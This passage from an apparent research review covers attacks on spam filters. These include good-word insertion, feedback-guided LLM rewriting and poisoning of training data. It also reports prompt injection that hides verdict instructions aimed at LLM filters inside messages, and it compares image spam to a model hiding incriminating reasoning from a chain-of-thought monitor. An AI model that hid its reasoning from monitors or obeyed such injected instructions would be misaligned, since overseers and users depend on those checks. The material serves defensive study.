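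Hotoğlu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. Five of the filters classified only 32% to 46% of them correctly, worse than guessing. The sixth, DistilBERT, classified 71% correctly. It was the only one trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on spam. The legitimate messages also came from GPT-3.5 and looked nothing like Enron's office mail, so the low scores may reflect unfamiliar mail more than evasion.

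Good words can still work on neural filters, but the most dramatic result may be due to how little of each message the filters read. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT, to recognise spam. They found good words by attacking a simpler classifier and inserted them at various points in the spam. When the words came at the very beginning, both models missed every spam message. Placing them after the first sentence raised the miss rate to between 27% and 53%, and placing them at the end had little effect. Tang and Li conclude that what a model reads first affects how it interprets the rest. But their models read only the first 32 tokens of each message, so a block of good words at the beginning would leave little or no spam for them to read. The test shows that a filter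 is easy to fool if it reads only part of a message, but it is weak evidence of how well good words work on a model that reads everything.

### Language models on both sides

Large language models can now classify spam from written instructions alone, much as reasoning monitors do. They can also rewrite spam far more fluently than a program that looks up synonyms. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails with instructions to address recipients by name, avoid urgency and deadlines, leave out sums of money, and still ask for the same information. In one example, a threat to block an account within 24 hours became a polite notice that an upgrade was available. The rewritten emails lowered the detection accuracy of Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, and of the language models tested as detectors. Unlike many of the messages in earlier experiments,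 these emails still made the request that the attack depends on.

Plain rewording has less effect on some newer models. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had a language model write six new versions of each of 3,300 emails. Qwen-2.5-72B classified the new versions less accurately than the originals, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to two percentage points. When the models could read only the subject and body, Qwen labelled 1,190 phishing emails as valid, compared with 33 for Gemini.

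Both models were poor at recognising ordinary spam, even without an attack. Qwen identified 25% of it and Gemini 29%, and they labelled most of the rest as valid mail, so a spammer would often not need to disguise a message. Giving the models the sender, links and attachment names made them worse at recognising spam but better at recognising phishing. Toth and colleagues attribute the poor results on spam to its similarity to legitimate marketing.

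Feedback still makes a large difference. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B with two collections of spam, one of them text messages, using only messages that the target had correctly identified as spam. In their own attacks, a language model rewrote each message, was told whether the new version had fooled the target and kept the original meaning, and tried again up to eight times. One attack gave the rewriting model the same general instructions each time. The other used additional models to work out why the target had flagged the message and what to change. The table gives the share of messages that got through, with the text messages first.

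| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases | 1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Instructions to the filter hidden in the message | 0% / 1% | 38% / 67% |
| Feedback with general instructions | 25% / 44% | 74% / 75% |
| Feedback with tailored instructions | 52% / 47% | 64% / 61% |

This resembles the results from twenty years earlier. Changes made without feedback almost always failed, while the same kind of attacker succeeded on a quarter to three quarters of messages after being told what worked. The attacker needed at most eight attempts per message, where Lowd and Meek's needed thousands, because a language model can make a sensible guess about what made the filter flag the message. With GPT-4o, the general method cost an average of 1.5 cents per message and the tailored one 7 cents. That would be expensive for bulk mail if every recipient needed a new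 version, but a spammer can send one successful version to many people.

Some attacks succeeded without access to the target filter. Messages that had evaded GPT-4o or Llama also got past a separate classifier 82% to 99% of the time, although that classifier caught about 90% of unaltered spam.

Hidden instructions that tell the filter what verdict to give are a new kind of attack, with no equivalent against a filter that adds up word scores. They worked on Llama but hardly ever on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to give its operator's instructions priority over text from users. A language model told to look for manipulation caught all of them, but it missed at least 92% of the spam rewritten with feedback, which read like ordinary text.

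Some of these successes would be useless to a spammer. The rewritten messages often had placeholders instead of links, phone numbers and email addresses. With Llama, the general method often produced short fragments of the original, which the model that checked their meaning still approved. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put the contact details back by hand. But links had limited the synonym attack on SpamAssassin, so a restored message might not get through. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are also old models. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled rewording well in Toth and colleagues' test, but that test gave the rewriter no feedback, so it doesn't show whether newer models would withstand the stronger attack.

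### When the filter learns from the attack

A filter that never changes gives the attacker an advantage that real filters don't. Karlberger and colleagues, for example, switched off SpamAssassin's learning so that the order of the test messages wouldn't affect the results. Lowd and Meek did let the filters adapt in one experiment. They added good words to the spam in one set of 5,000 messages, then retrained the filters with multiple copies of those messages to give them extra weight. Then they added words from the same lists to the spam in a second set.

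Before retraining, adding good words found through feedback made the naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and got nearly all spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters treated the good words as evidence of spam, and they blocked about as much spam under attack as they had originally blocked with no attack.

Conditions in this experiment favoured the filters. Every attack message used for retraining was correctly labelled, and the spammer kept using the same words afterwards. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data. The experiment shows that a filter can quickly learn to recognise a known attack, but not how well it would do against a spammer who looks for new words after every update. Lowd and Meek say retraining works only if operators can update the filter faster than spammers can find new good words.

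## Poisoning: attacks on what a filter learns

Retraining on recent mail helps a filter recognise new attacks, but it also lets spammers poison the filter by writing part of its training data. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed how much damage a small number of messages could do to SpamBayes, the Bayesian filter described in the first section.

### What the attacker controls

The attacks depend on the attacker being able to send messages that the victim will later use for training, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. In their scenario, an organisation retrains its shared filter regularly, perhaps once a week. If it retrains on all incoming mail, that includes the attack messages. If staff label the training messages by hand, they will correctly label the attack messages as spam, but the filter will still learn from them. An organisation that retrains only on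 the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, but an attacker may be able to write messages that the filter gets wrong.

The researchers let the attacker write anything in the body of a message but not choose the headers, and they assumed that the victim always labelled the attack messages as spam. Under these rules, the attacker could not train the filter to accept spam, but could put ordinary words into spam so that the filter learned to rate ordinary mail as more likely to be spam.

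The word "meeting" from the first section shows how this works. It appeared in 10 of 1,000 spam messages and 200 of 1,000 legitimate ones, which gave it a score of about 0.048. Suppose an attacker sends 100 spam messages that contain the word, and the filter trains on them. Now 110 of 1,100 spam messages contain "meeting", or 10%, and its score is

P(meeting) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) ≈ 0.33

The word is still evidence of ham, but much weaker. Before the attack, a message whose only informative tokens were three such words would have scored about 0.003. Afterwards it scores 0.24, above the 0.15 limit for ham, so the filter labels it "unsure".

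The scores of rare words change much more. A client's name that appears in one legitimate message and no spam has a score of 0.25 after the correction for rare tokens. If the same 100 attack messages contain the name, its score rises to 0.98.

### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can include as many words as possible in the attack message. Adding a word does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Each extra word can only help the attacker, so the ideal attack message would contain every word that might appear in the victim's mail.

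Nelson and colleagues approximated this with two word lists. One was the 98,568-word English dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The other was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet discussions, and it included slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out. The researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email.

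With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell version did less damage, but the researchers judged that either would leave most users with no reason to keep the filter on. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a thesis that repeats the experiments, reports that the size of the training set and its proportion of spam made little difference.

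An attack with only 101 messages works because most words are rare. The messages put every word on the list into at least 2% of the spam. Any listed word that appears in less than 2% of legitimate mail then becomes evidence of spam, and most of the vocabulary is that rare.

The attack is larger than the figure of 1% suggests, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because each attack message contains an entire word list. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet version adds about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original mail contained, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. A message with 90,000 different words takes up hundreds of kilobytes, so a simple size limit would stop it. The researchers replied that an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test this. Spreading the words over many shorter messages would hide the attack better, but the attacker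 would then need far more than 101 messages.

### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular message needs far fewer words. To stop a competitor's bid, for example, the attacker could send the victim spam that contains the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Bids often follow a template, which makes more of the words easy to guess.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 legitimate messages, simulating an attacker who correctly guessed each word of the target message with a fixed probability. The attacker sent 300 messages to a victim whose filter was also trained on 5,000 others. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

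An attacker can succeed by guessing only some of the target's words because wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack. The words in the attack messages become much more suspicious, while the scores of the target's other words hardly fall. In the earlier example, the score of a second word with the same counts as "meeting" but absent from the attack messages would drop only from 0.048 to 0.043.

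The number of messages the attack needs is less certain. In the original experiment, an attack with 100 messages and half of the words guessed changed the verdict 32% of the time. When Barreno repeated the attack with the same number of messages and an inbox of the same size, it succeeded nearly every time.

### Two defences

Since each attack message makes the filter worse, the operator can measure the effect of every message before the filter learns from it. Nelson and colleagues call this defence Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The operator draws a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50 from existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and another without it, and compares their mistakes on the test set. After five rounds with different samples, the operator discards the message if it causes too many extra errors on average.

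RONI caught every dictionary message in the test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between those values separated the two groups. But the test was small, and a single message has far more influence on a filter trained on 20 others than on one trained on 10,000.

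RONI could not tell the focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because a focused attack damages the filter's verdict on a message that has not arrived yet. Unless the test set happens to contain similar mail, the filter will do about as well when trained with the attack message as without it.

The other defence leaves the attack messages in the training data and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so there may still be a score that separates them. The operator trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and calculates for each possible threshold t

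g(t) = N_S,<(t) / [N_S,<(t) + N_H,>(t)]

where N_S,<(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and N_H,>(t) is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. As t increases, g rises from 0 to 1. One version of the defence puts the upper limit for ham where g is 0.05 and the lower limit for spam where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With the new thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam at any strength of attack, and labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, so users would have had to sort nearly all their spam by hand. Nelson and colleagues describe both defences as successful, which overstates how well this one worked.

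### Little sign of it in ordinary mail

The idea dates back to at least 2004, when a presentation by SpamAssassin (2004) described "an attack that does work", in which spammers fill their messages with conversational words and users then train their filters on them. The presentation cited *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. According to Graham-Cumming, this lowered the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

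Mason therefore had good reason to watch for the attack. When the paper on SpamBayes came out, Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, told the filter's mailing list that the paper's attack was very similar to the 2004 one, but that spammers had shown no sign of using such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting the number of tokens a filter learns from any one message, and thought RONI might be worth adding anyway. Van Gasse (2008), in the same *interesting paper* thread, replied that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he chose training messages by hand.

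Some filters may have been poisoned by accident. In 2004, a SpamBayes user complained that more and more spam ended with short stories or lists of innocent words, and that the filter now rated over half of the user's spam no higher than "suspect". A SpamBayes developer replied in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter* (Montanaro, 2004), reporting no such problem despite receiving plenty of spam and suggesting that the user's training data might contain mistakes. The spammers had probably added the words to get those particular messages delivered. But once a user labels such a message as spam, the filter learns to treat the innocent words as signs of spam too, as in a weak dictionary attack. Postini, which sold a competing kind of filter, warned customers about this effect.

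In 2006, Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling other kinds of filters believed in Bayesian poisoning, while those that made Bayesian filters dismissed it. He then devised his own attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". The filter retrained itself on its own classifications, so each message increased its spam total without adding to the count for any real spam word. This made all the real spam words look rarer in spam than before.

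The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through. The filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. An operator could defeat the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records or by not training the filter on its own classifications. Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

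Spammers also had little to gain from a dictionary attack. The attacker has to send all the extra mail, but if the victim switches off the filter, every other spammer benefits equally. The attack might not work on a filter that uses evidence besides words, which is why Barreno expected that it might have only a small effect on SpamAssassin.

### False reports at Gmail

Poisoning was much more attractive at large webmail services, where users' reports train a filter that protects everyone. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, a short account of Google's system, explain that it relied heavily on users to report spam. Many users rarely or never reported it, and many rarely checked their spam folders for legitimate mail. Anyone willing to click "Not Spam" thousands of times would therefore have faced few conflicting reports from honest users.

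Spammers poisoned Gmail's sender reputations by opening accounts, sending themselves spam and marking it as legitimate. Hearn (2014), in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, drew on about four and a half years in Gmail's abuse team and wrote that this was "not a theoretical problem". Gmail based each sender's reputation on how often its mail was spam, and users' reports counted for much more than the filter's own verdicts. Google needed a great many users to collect enough reports, so accounts had to be free, which let spammers open them too.

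The main cost of such an attack was the accounts. Google made it harder to open them in bulk, and Hearn estimated that their black-market price rose from about $25 to $100 per thousand. Spammers could also use accounts stolen from real people. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let the spammers' servers send for longer before the filter blocked them. By looking for groups of accounts with similar voting behaviour, the researchers identified 1.1 million possibly hijacked accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

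The attacks continued after Gmail's filter had become much more sophisticated. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account from inside Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Spammers made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are good evidence that spammers thought poisoning was worth the effort, but not that it got much spam delivered.

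These attackers put false labels on the training data, which the SpamBayes experiments had ruled out. Their aim was also different, since false "not spam" votes make a filter miss spam, which earns the spammer money directly. This kind of poisoning was practical for groups that controlled many accounts on a shared service. It was useless against a personal filter, because only the owner could label the messages.

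Mass voting is also conspicuous. Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or internet addresses. Operators should also compare each new version of a filter with the previous one before releasing it, and test it on a fixed set of messages with known labels.

### Why targeted poisoning is hard to see

Such checks are much weaker against an attack on one victim's mail. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published by the security company Kaspersky, describes an experiment on DeepQuarantine. This neural network holds suspicious email until the company's other filters can scan it again. It examines technical headers and uses the other filters' verdicts as its training labels.

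The imagined attacker wanted DeepQuarantine to hold back all mail from a rival company. The attacker would find out what headers the rival's mail software produced, imitate them in obvious spam, and send it to Kaspersky's customers. The other filters would correctly label the messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine would learn to associate the rival's headers with spam. The attacker wouldn't need access to anyone's account or any expertise in machine learning.

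The simplest version of the attack needed fake messages to make up about 5% of the training data. If Kaspersky trained on 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, and the company's monitoring would probably detect them. But some mail programs include the time of sending in a message's ID. When the researchers gave the fake messages a timestamp matching the new model's release date, 0.1% of the training data, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million, was enough to make the model treat the rival's mail as suspicious on that day.

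Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision or its recall, the share of spam it caught. Mail from one company is such a small part of the total that blocking all of it barely affects an average. The researchers also put the same proportion of fake messages in the test data as in the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail, so the model got credit for flagging the fakes.

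Comparing the whole distribution of the model's scores on legitimate mail before and after retraining worked better. It exposed most of the attacks but missed one that used timestamps a year ahead. The poisoning had no visible effect until that date, so even a trial release to a few customers would not have revealed it.

The victim of a targeted attack may not notice either. A company that never receives a bid may assume that nobody sent one, and Barreno doubts that any but the most sophisticated users could tell which spam might damage their filter. There is no good public evidence that anyone has used targeted poisoning against a real spam filter. That is less reassuring than the same lack of evidence for dictionary attacks, which are easier to notice because an organisation that suddenly lost a third of its legitimate mail would soon look for the cause.

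## How spam tactics changed over the years

Outside the large webmail services, spammers showed little interest in poisoning filters, but they constantly disguised their messages. Several research groups have traced these disguises by running filters on archived spam and counting the tricks that appeared each year. The counts measure tactic turnover, the replacement of one evasion method by another. They also give some idea of how long a new detection method keeps working once attackers have encountered it.

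### Early tricks

Some of the first tricks made spam easier to catch. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that spammers had begun to write "V1agra" for "Viagra". His filter gave the misspelling a spam probability of 0.9998, compared with 0.9848 for the correct spelling. Graham's legitimate mail often mentioned Viagra, because much of it was about spam, but legitimate senders have no reason to misspell the word. A new misspelling therefore helps only until the filter learns it. Breaking up words with spaces, sending the text as an image and hiding it in a small program also failed because each left traces that are rare in legitimate mail.

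Graham's filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. Most of the spam it missed was a little ordinary text with a link to a website that contained the sales pitch. Graham thought the only promising strategy was to rewrite spam in less obvious language, which bulk-mailing software could not do and which he wrote "would take AI."

According to *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007), 5% of spam at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, replaced letters with their numeric HTML codes in 2003. A word like "free" then looked normal to the reader but not to the filter. Legitimate senders rarely encode ordinary letters, so the trick was easy to detect, and spammers had stopped using it by 2004. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible HTML tags rose from 7% to 15%. There are many ways to split a word, some of which were hard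 to detect.

Spammers were also using more tricks per message. Hulten and colleagues at Microsoft compared two samples of Hotmail spam from about a year apart, and conference notes published by Apache (2004) give the results. The average rose from 1.33 to 1.73 tricks per message, and the share of spam padded with harmless links rose from zero to 10%. Graham-Cumming (2004) had predicted in *Novelty, Trends and Questions* that spam would become simpler, but conceded a year later that this was happening more slowly than he expected.

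### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, used old filters to measure how spam changed. Each release of SpamAssassin has rules for the tricks its developers knew about at the time. The researchers ran each of six releases, dated from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to early 2010. The messages came from spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence. The researchers turned off all rules that consult block lists because they could not reconstruct the lists' earlier contents.

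Of the 655 rules in the 2002 release, only 308 remained in the next release, nine months later. Between the 2005 and 2007 releases, the developers removed 231 of 500 rules and added 367.

Guerra and colleagues first counted only the rules that were new in each release. On average, messages matched the most of these rules in the year of the release and fewer in later years. The exception was the 2009 release, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted to.

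They then compared the complete rulesets, counting the one with the most matches on a message as the best for that message. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was best for more than 65% of 2006 spam but less than 30% of 2007 spam. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out.

Old tactics never disappeared. In 2010, the newest ruleset worked best on 60% of spam, release 3.2.0 on more than 15%, and the older releases on much of the rest. The published shares add up to more than 100%, so the exact split is uncertain. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers were using old bulk-mail software or still believed the old tricks worked. The share that release 3.2.0 matched best had risen again by 2010, perhaps because spammers had returned to tactics that the newer release did not cover well. If so, the cycle was the same as in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated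 game, where retraining on the latest attacks made earlier ones work again.

Spammers also kept sending some kinds of spam long after filters could detect them. Guerra and colleagues grouped the messages by which releases gave them at least the usual 5.0 points:

- About 41% of the archive was "classical" spam. Every release caught more than half of it, and the two newest caught at least 97%. It still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the study.
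- Another 36% got past the three oldest releases at least 93% of the time, but the two newest caught at least 99% of it. It still made up almost half of all spam at the end of the study.
- About 12% got past every release except the newest.
- The remaining 11% got past all six releases most of the time. Most of it dated from before 2002.

Guerra and colleagues suspect that the last group was old spam that still earlier filters had nearly eliminated, not the most sophisticated spam. By 2002 it was so rare that the developers no longer needed rules for it. A filter that keeps only the rules it currently needs can therefore become vulnerable to old spam.

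### Tactics that died and tactics that spread

After each release, spammers reduced their use of most of the tactics that its new rules detected, but they used some of them more. The table gives examples from Guerra and colleagues, with the share of spam that used each tactic before and after the release that added a rule to detect it.

| Tactic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
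| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Message in HTML only | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer identifies itself by a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |

Many of the tactics that disappeared were careless mistakes in forged headers, which the author of a bulk-mail program could correct once for all its users. Of the ten surviving tactics that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern the name by which a sending computer introduces itself. The growth of these five may have had little to do with filter rules, since spammers had moved to sending mail through networks of hijacked home computers, which could have made such names more common anyway.

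Pu and Webb (2006) had already named the two patterns "extinction" and "co-existence" in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages that South African mail servers received between 2003 and 2007. Both studies used SpamAssassin's tests to measure how common each tactic was from month to month. Tactics that fluctuated or showed mixed trends went into a third category, "complex".

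| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existing | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Both studies found that about half of all tactics died out, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the trends, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. They did not count a tactic as co-existing if it was missing in the final month, and they counted one that never appeared as extinct. They had only about 3,400 messages per month, compared with almost 39,000 in the original study, so a rare tactic could easily be missing from one month by chance. They also used a later version of SpamAssassin, with many different tests. Irwin and Friedman warn that these differences severely limit the comparison.

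### Slow overall, fast after a release

Terry Sullivan reached a very different conclusion in *The Myth of Spam Volatility* (2004). The data came from Juntunen (2004), who had kept all the spam he received since late 2000, about 12,000 messages, and run it through SpamAssassin with its default rules. Juntunen described this work on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list after Montanaro had warned against testing filters on old messages.

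According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan analysed 2,500 messages with principal component analysis, a method that condenses many measurements into a few. Two components captured 86% of the information about which rules the messages matched. The first, which stayed the same over time, accounted for 70%, and the second, which changed, accounted for 16%. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly.

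This analysis probably understates the change. All the mail came from one person, and Juntunen used a single version of the filter. If that version had no rule for a new trick, the trick would not have appeared in the data.

Spam can change slowly overall even if spammers react quickly to each new filter, because a small change may be enough to get a message through. Suppose a message matches six rules worth 1 point each, and the filter blocks anything that scores 5 or more. If the spammer removes two of the six features those rules detect, the message scores 4 and gets through. An archive study would find little change, because the other four features remain.

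An archive also mixes messages from many spammers. Some may react within days, while others keep using the same software for years. The average changes slowly even if the most capable spammers, whose messages are most likely to reach an inbox, change fast.

Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman found evidence of both slow and fast change. When they tested old and new learning filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the filters' performance. Yet filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. At Hotmail, some filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of past mail, but spammers adapted within a week of the techniques' deployment. The three researchers could not tell whether spam was becoming harder to filter or spammers were just rotating among techniques.

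*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had not changed much over two years in which both the filter and spam had evolved. Rotation of tactics would fit this result. Good results on archived attacks are therefore a poor guide to how long a new detection method will last.

### Did filters cause the changes?

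Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and then use those tactics less. However, much of the pattern in their data could have appeared even if spammers had never reacted. Developers write rules from spam they have already seen, so a ruleset from January 2007 should fit the spam of 2006 best, whether or not spammers react to it. Developers also concentrate on common tactics. Guerra and colleagues estimate that developers wrote rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total. A tactic that rises and falls for any reason is likely to get its own rule near its peak, and its later decline will look like a response to the rule.

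The sharp drop for release 3.2.0 may also be partly due to how the archive's owner collected the spam. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) studied 5.5 million messages from the same archive. They report that its volume jumped in 2006 because one trap accepted mail for a wild-card address and received more and more spam, most of it duplicates. The owner disabled that address after 2006. Guerra and colleagues thought that the spam of 2006 had "some peculiarities" that spammers quickly abandoned when release 3.2.0 came out, but some of these may have disappeared from the archive because the address no longer collected spam.

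Even a stable set of traps would not receive the same spam as real users. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman note that spammers use different techniques for different recipients. Spammers send test messages at large providers such as Hotmail, but nobody would do that just to reach a spam trap, so archives like this one probably contain too little of the most carefully adapted spam.

The timing of one decline also fits the theory poorly. Pu and Webb argued that spammers gradually gave up HTML-based disguises after late 2003 because filters could detect them. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules for these disguises first appeared in its June 2004 release and took this as support, but the decline had begun about six months earlier. Other filters may have caught the disguises sooner, as Hotmail's did with encoded letters, but if so, SpamAssassin's release date does not show when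 spammers first came under pressure.

Spam tactics can disappear for reasons unrelated to filters. *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a blog post by a member of Microsoft's anti-spam staff, reports that a typical run of similar messages lasted about a week. One run in September 2004, which demanded that the news presenter Dan Rather be fired, ended after nine days. The author had predicted it would last less than ten.

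The products and stories in spam change too. Wang and colleagues sorted the messages in the archive into ten topics and found that business news was the most common until 2004. The leading topic then changed often, from software to sexual products, free offers, medicines and, most recently, fake account notices. Each change alters the words a filter has to classify, even if the spammer only wanted to sell something else. Spammers also came to use the Cc and Bcc fields less. Wang and colleagues suggest that filters may have counted the recipients, or that people may have learned to distrust messages with long lists of them.

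The experience at Hotmail is better evidence that filters cause spammers to change tactics. Its staff knew when they deployed a technique and could watch what spammers did over the following days. The history of the two HTML tricks also suggests that spammers were reacting to filters, since the easily detected trick vanished while the other became twice as common. But Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman give no figures for how much performance the Hotmail techniques lost in that first week.

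### Image spam

Most of these tactics changed the text that a filter reads. In image spam, the sales pitch is in a picture, and the text around it is harmless or random. A filter that scores words finds nothing incriminating, however well it is trained. Software for reading text in images existed, but Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman judged it too slow for email servers and probably not accurate enough against spammers trying to defeat it.

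Spammers first tried altering images to evade filters in 2003 and 2004, according to Kaspersky's security bulletin for 2006. Generating a different image for each message took too many resources, so they went back to HTML tricks. In 2005 they tried to get past the filters by sending their messages faster. By 2006 filters reacted too quickly for that to work, and spammers returned to altered images, which then became popular.

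Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe how spammers who used images responded to filters. At first, spammers mostly stored the images on websites and linked to them, which kept the messages small. Many email providers responded by blocking images from the web, so spammers put the images in the messages themselves. The images were identical across millions of messages, so filter developers began matching them against known examples. Spammers then varied each image at random, and some cut it into pieces that the recipient's mail program would reassemble.

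Kaspersky's analysts found copies of the same advertisement with different backgrounds, fonts, text sizes and line breaks. In August 2006, spammers introduced animated images. Some showed the advertisement between frames of meaningless shapes that flashed by too fast for a person to notice. By October, spammers had also split the text across frames, with one or two lines in each, so that the frames together formed a complete message on the screen. Animated spam peaked in September and October and declined sharply from late November.

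Filters could catch many of these messages without reading the words. According to Kaspersky, developers looked for properties that were unusual in legitimate images, such as a lot of text, few colours or odd colour combinations. They also grouped similar images, so a few samples were enough to block a whole mailing. Meanwhile, spammers distorted the images so much that recipients had trouble reading them, and Kaspersky concluded that the method had reached a dead end.

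Nobody knows exactly how common image spam was. Kaspersky called 2006 "the year of graphical spam", but Wang and colleagues found image attachments in less than 5% of the archive's messages in every year. The many duplicates that reached the wild-card address in 2006 may have lowered that year's share, and counting attachments would miss linked images.

Image spam is the clearest case of attackers moving the evidence out of the text that the classifier checked. A reasoning monitor could fail in the same way if a model did its incriminating reasoning outside its chain of thought. The need to keep images readable to people helped to end image spam, but a model's hidden reasoning would not have that constraint.

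### AI-written spam

Spammers now have the AI that Graham said they would need. Wang (2025) reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that language models were writing more than 51% of spam by April 2025. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda made this estimate. They could not directly tell whether a person or a model had written an email, so they calibrated their detection methods on emails sent before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, because people had almost certainly written those. Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the AI-written share rose continually from that launch until early 2024.

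The researchers found that attackers used AI to polish their wording and to produce several versions of the same message. Varying a message can help it get past filters that look for copies of known spam, and spammers used to insert random text for the same purpose. The study shows that spammers have adopted AI on a large scale, but not how much it helps them get past filters, because Barracuda had detected every email in the sample as malicious or unwanted.

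Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing (emails that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money), has data on the phishing that gets past filters. In its *Phishing Trends Report*, AI-written messages made up a steady 1% to 4% of reported threats before rising to 56% in December 2025 and falling back to 40% in January 2026. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) also puts the share below 5% for most of 2025, when more than half of Barracuda's spam was already AI-written.

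The two sets of figures need not conflict. Bulk advertising and phishing are different businesses. In the Barracuda study, AI had written only about 14% of the emails that impersonated a colleague or business partner to obtain money. The two companies may also use different standards for deciding that AI wrote a message. Hoxhunt's surge is too recent and too uneven to establish a trend, since a few large campaigns could greatly change the figure for a single month.

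Attackers can change their wording while keeping the same infrastructure. The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204% as firms face a malicious email* describes research by the security company Cofense, which found that 76% of the web addresses used to start an infection in 2025 were unique, but the attackers reused the same hidden infrastructure behind them. AI makes it easy to vary the text, but replacing servers still takes money and effort, so defenders can use them to detect attackers.

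Some attackers avoid the text of emails altogether. One method is to put a link in a QR code, which hides it in an image much as image spam hid the sales pitch. Use of this method has not grown steadily. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, records a 9% fall in the use of QR codes that quarter. Another method is to send text messages, which don't pass through email filters. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, phishing by text message increased by 40% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

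Attackers have also begun to put instructions to the AI systems that scan email in text that the recipient is unlikely to notice. Sultana and colleagues tested similar instructions. Kaspersky already listed hiding text from the reader among spammers' standard methods in 2006. The evidence from real email consists of individual examples, which show that attackers are trying the method but not how often they use it or how well it works.

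## Defences: features, ensembles, retraining and limits on feedback

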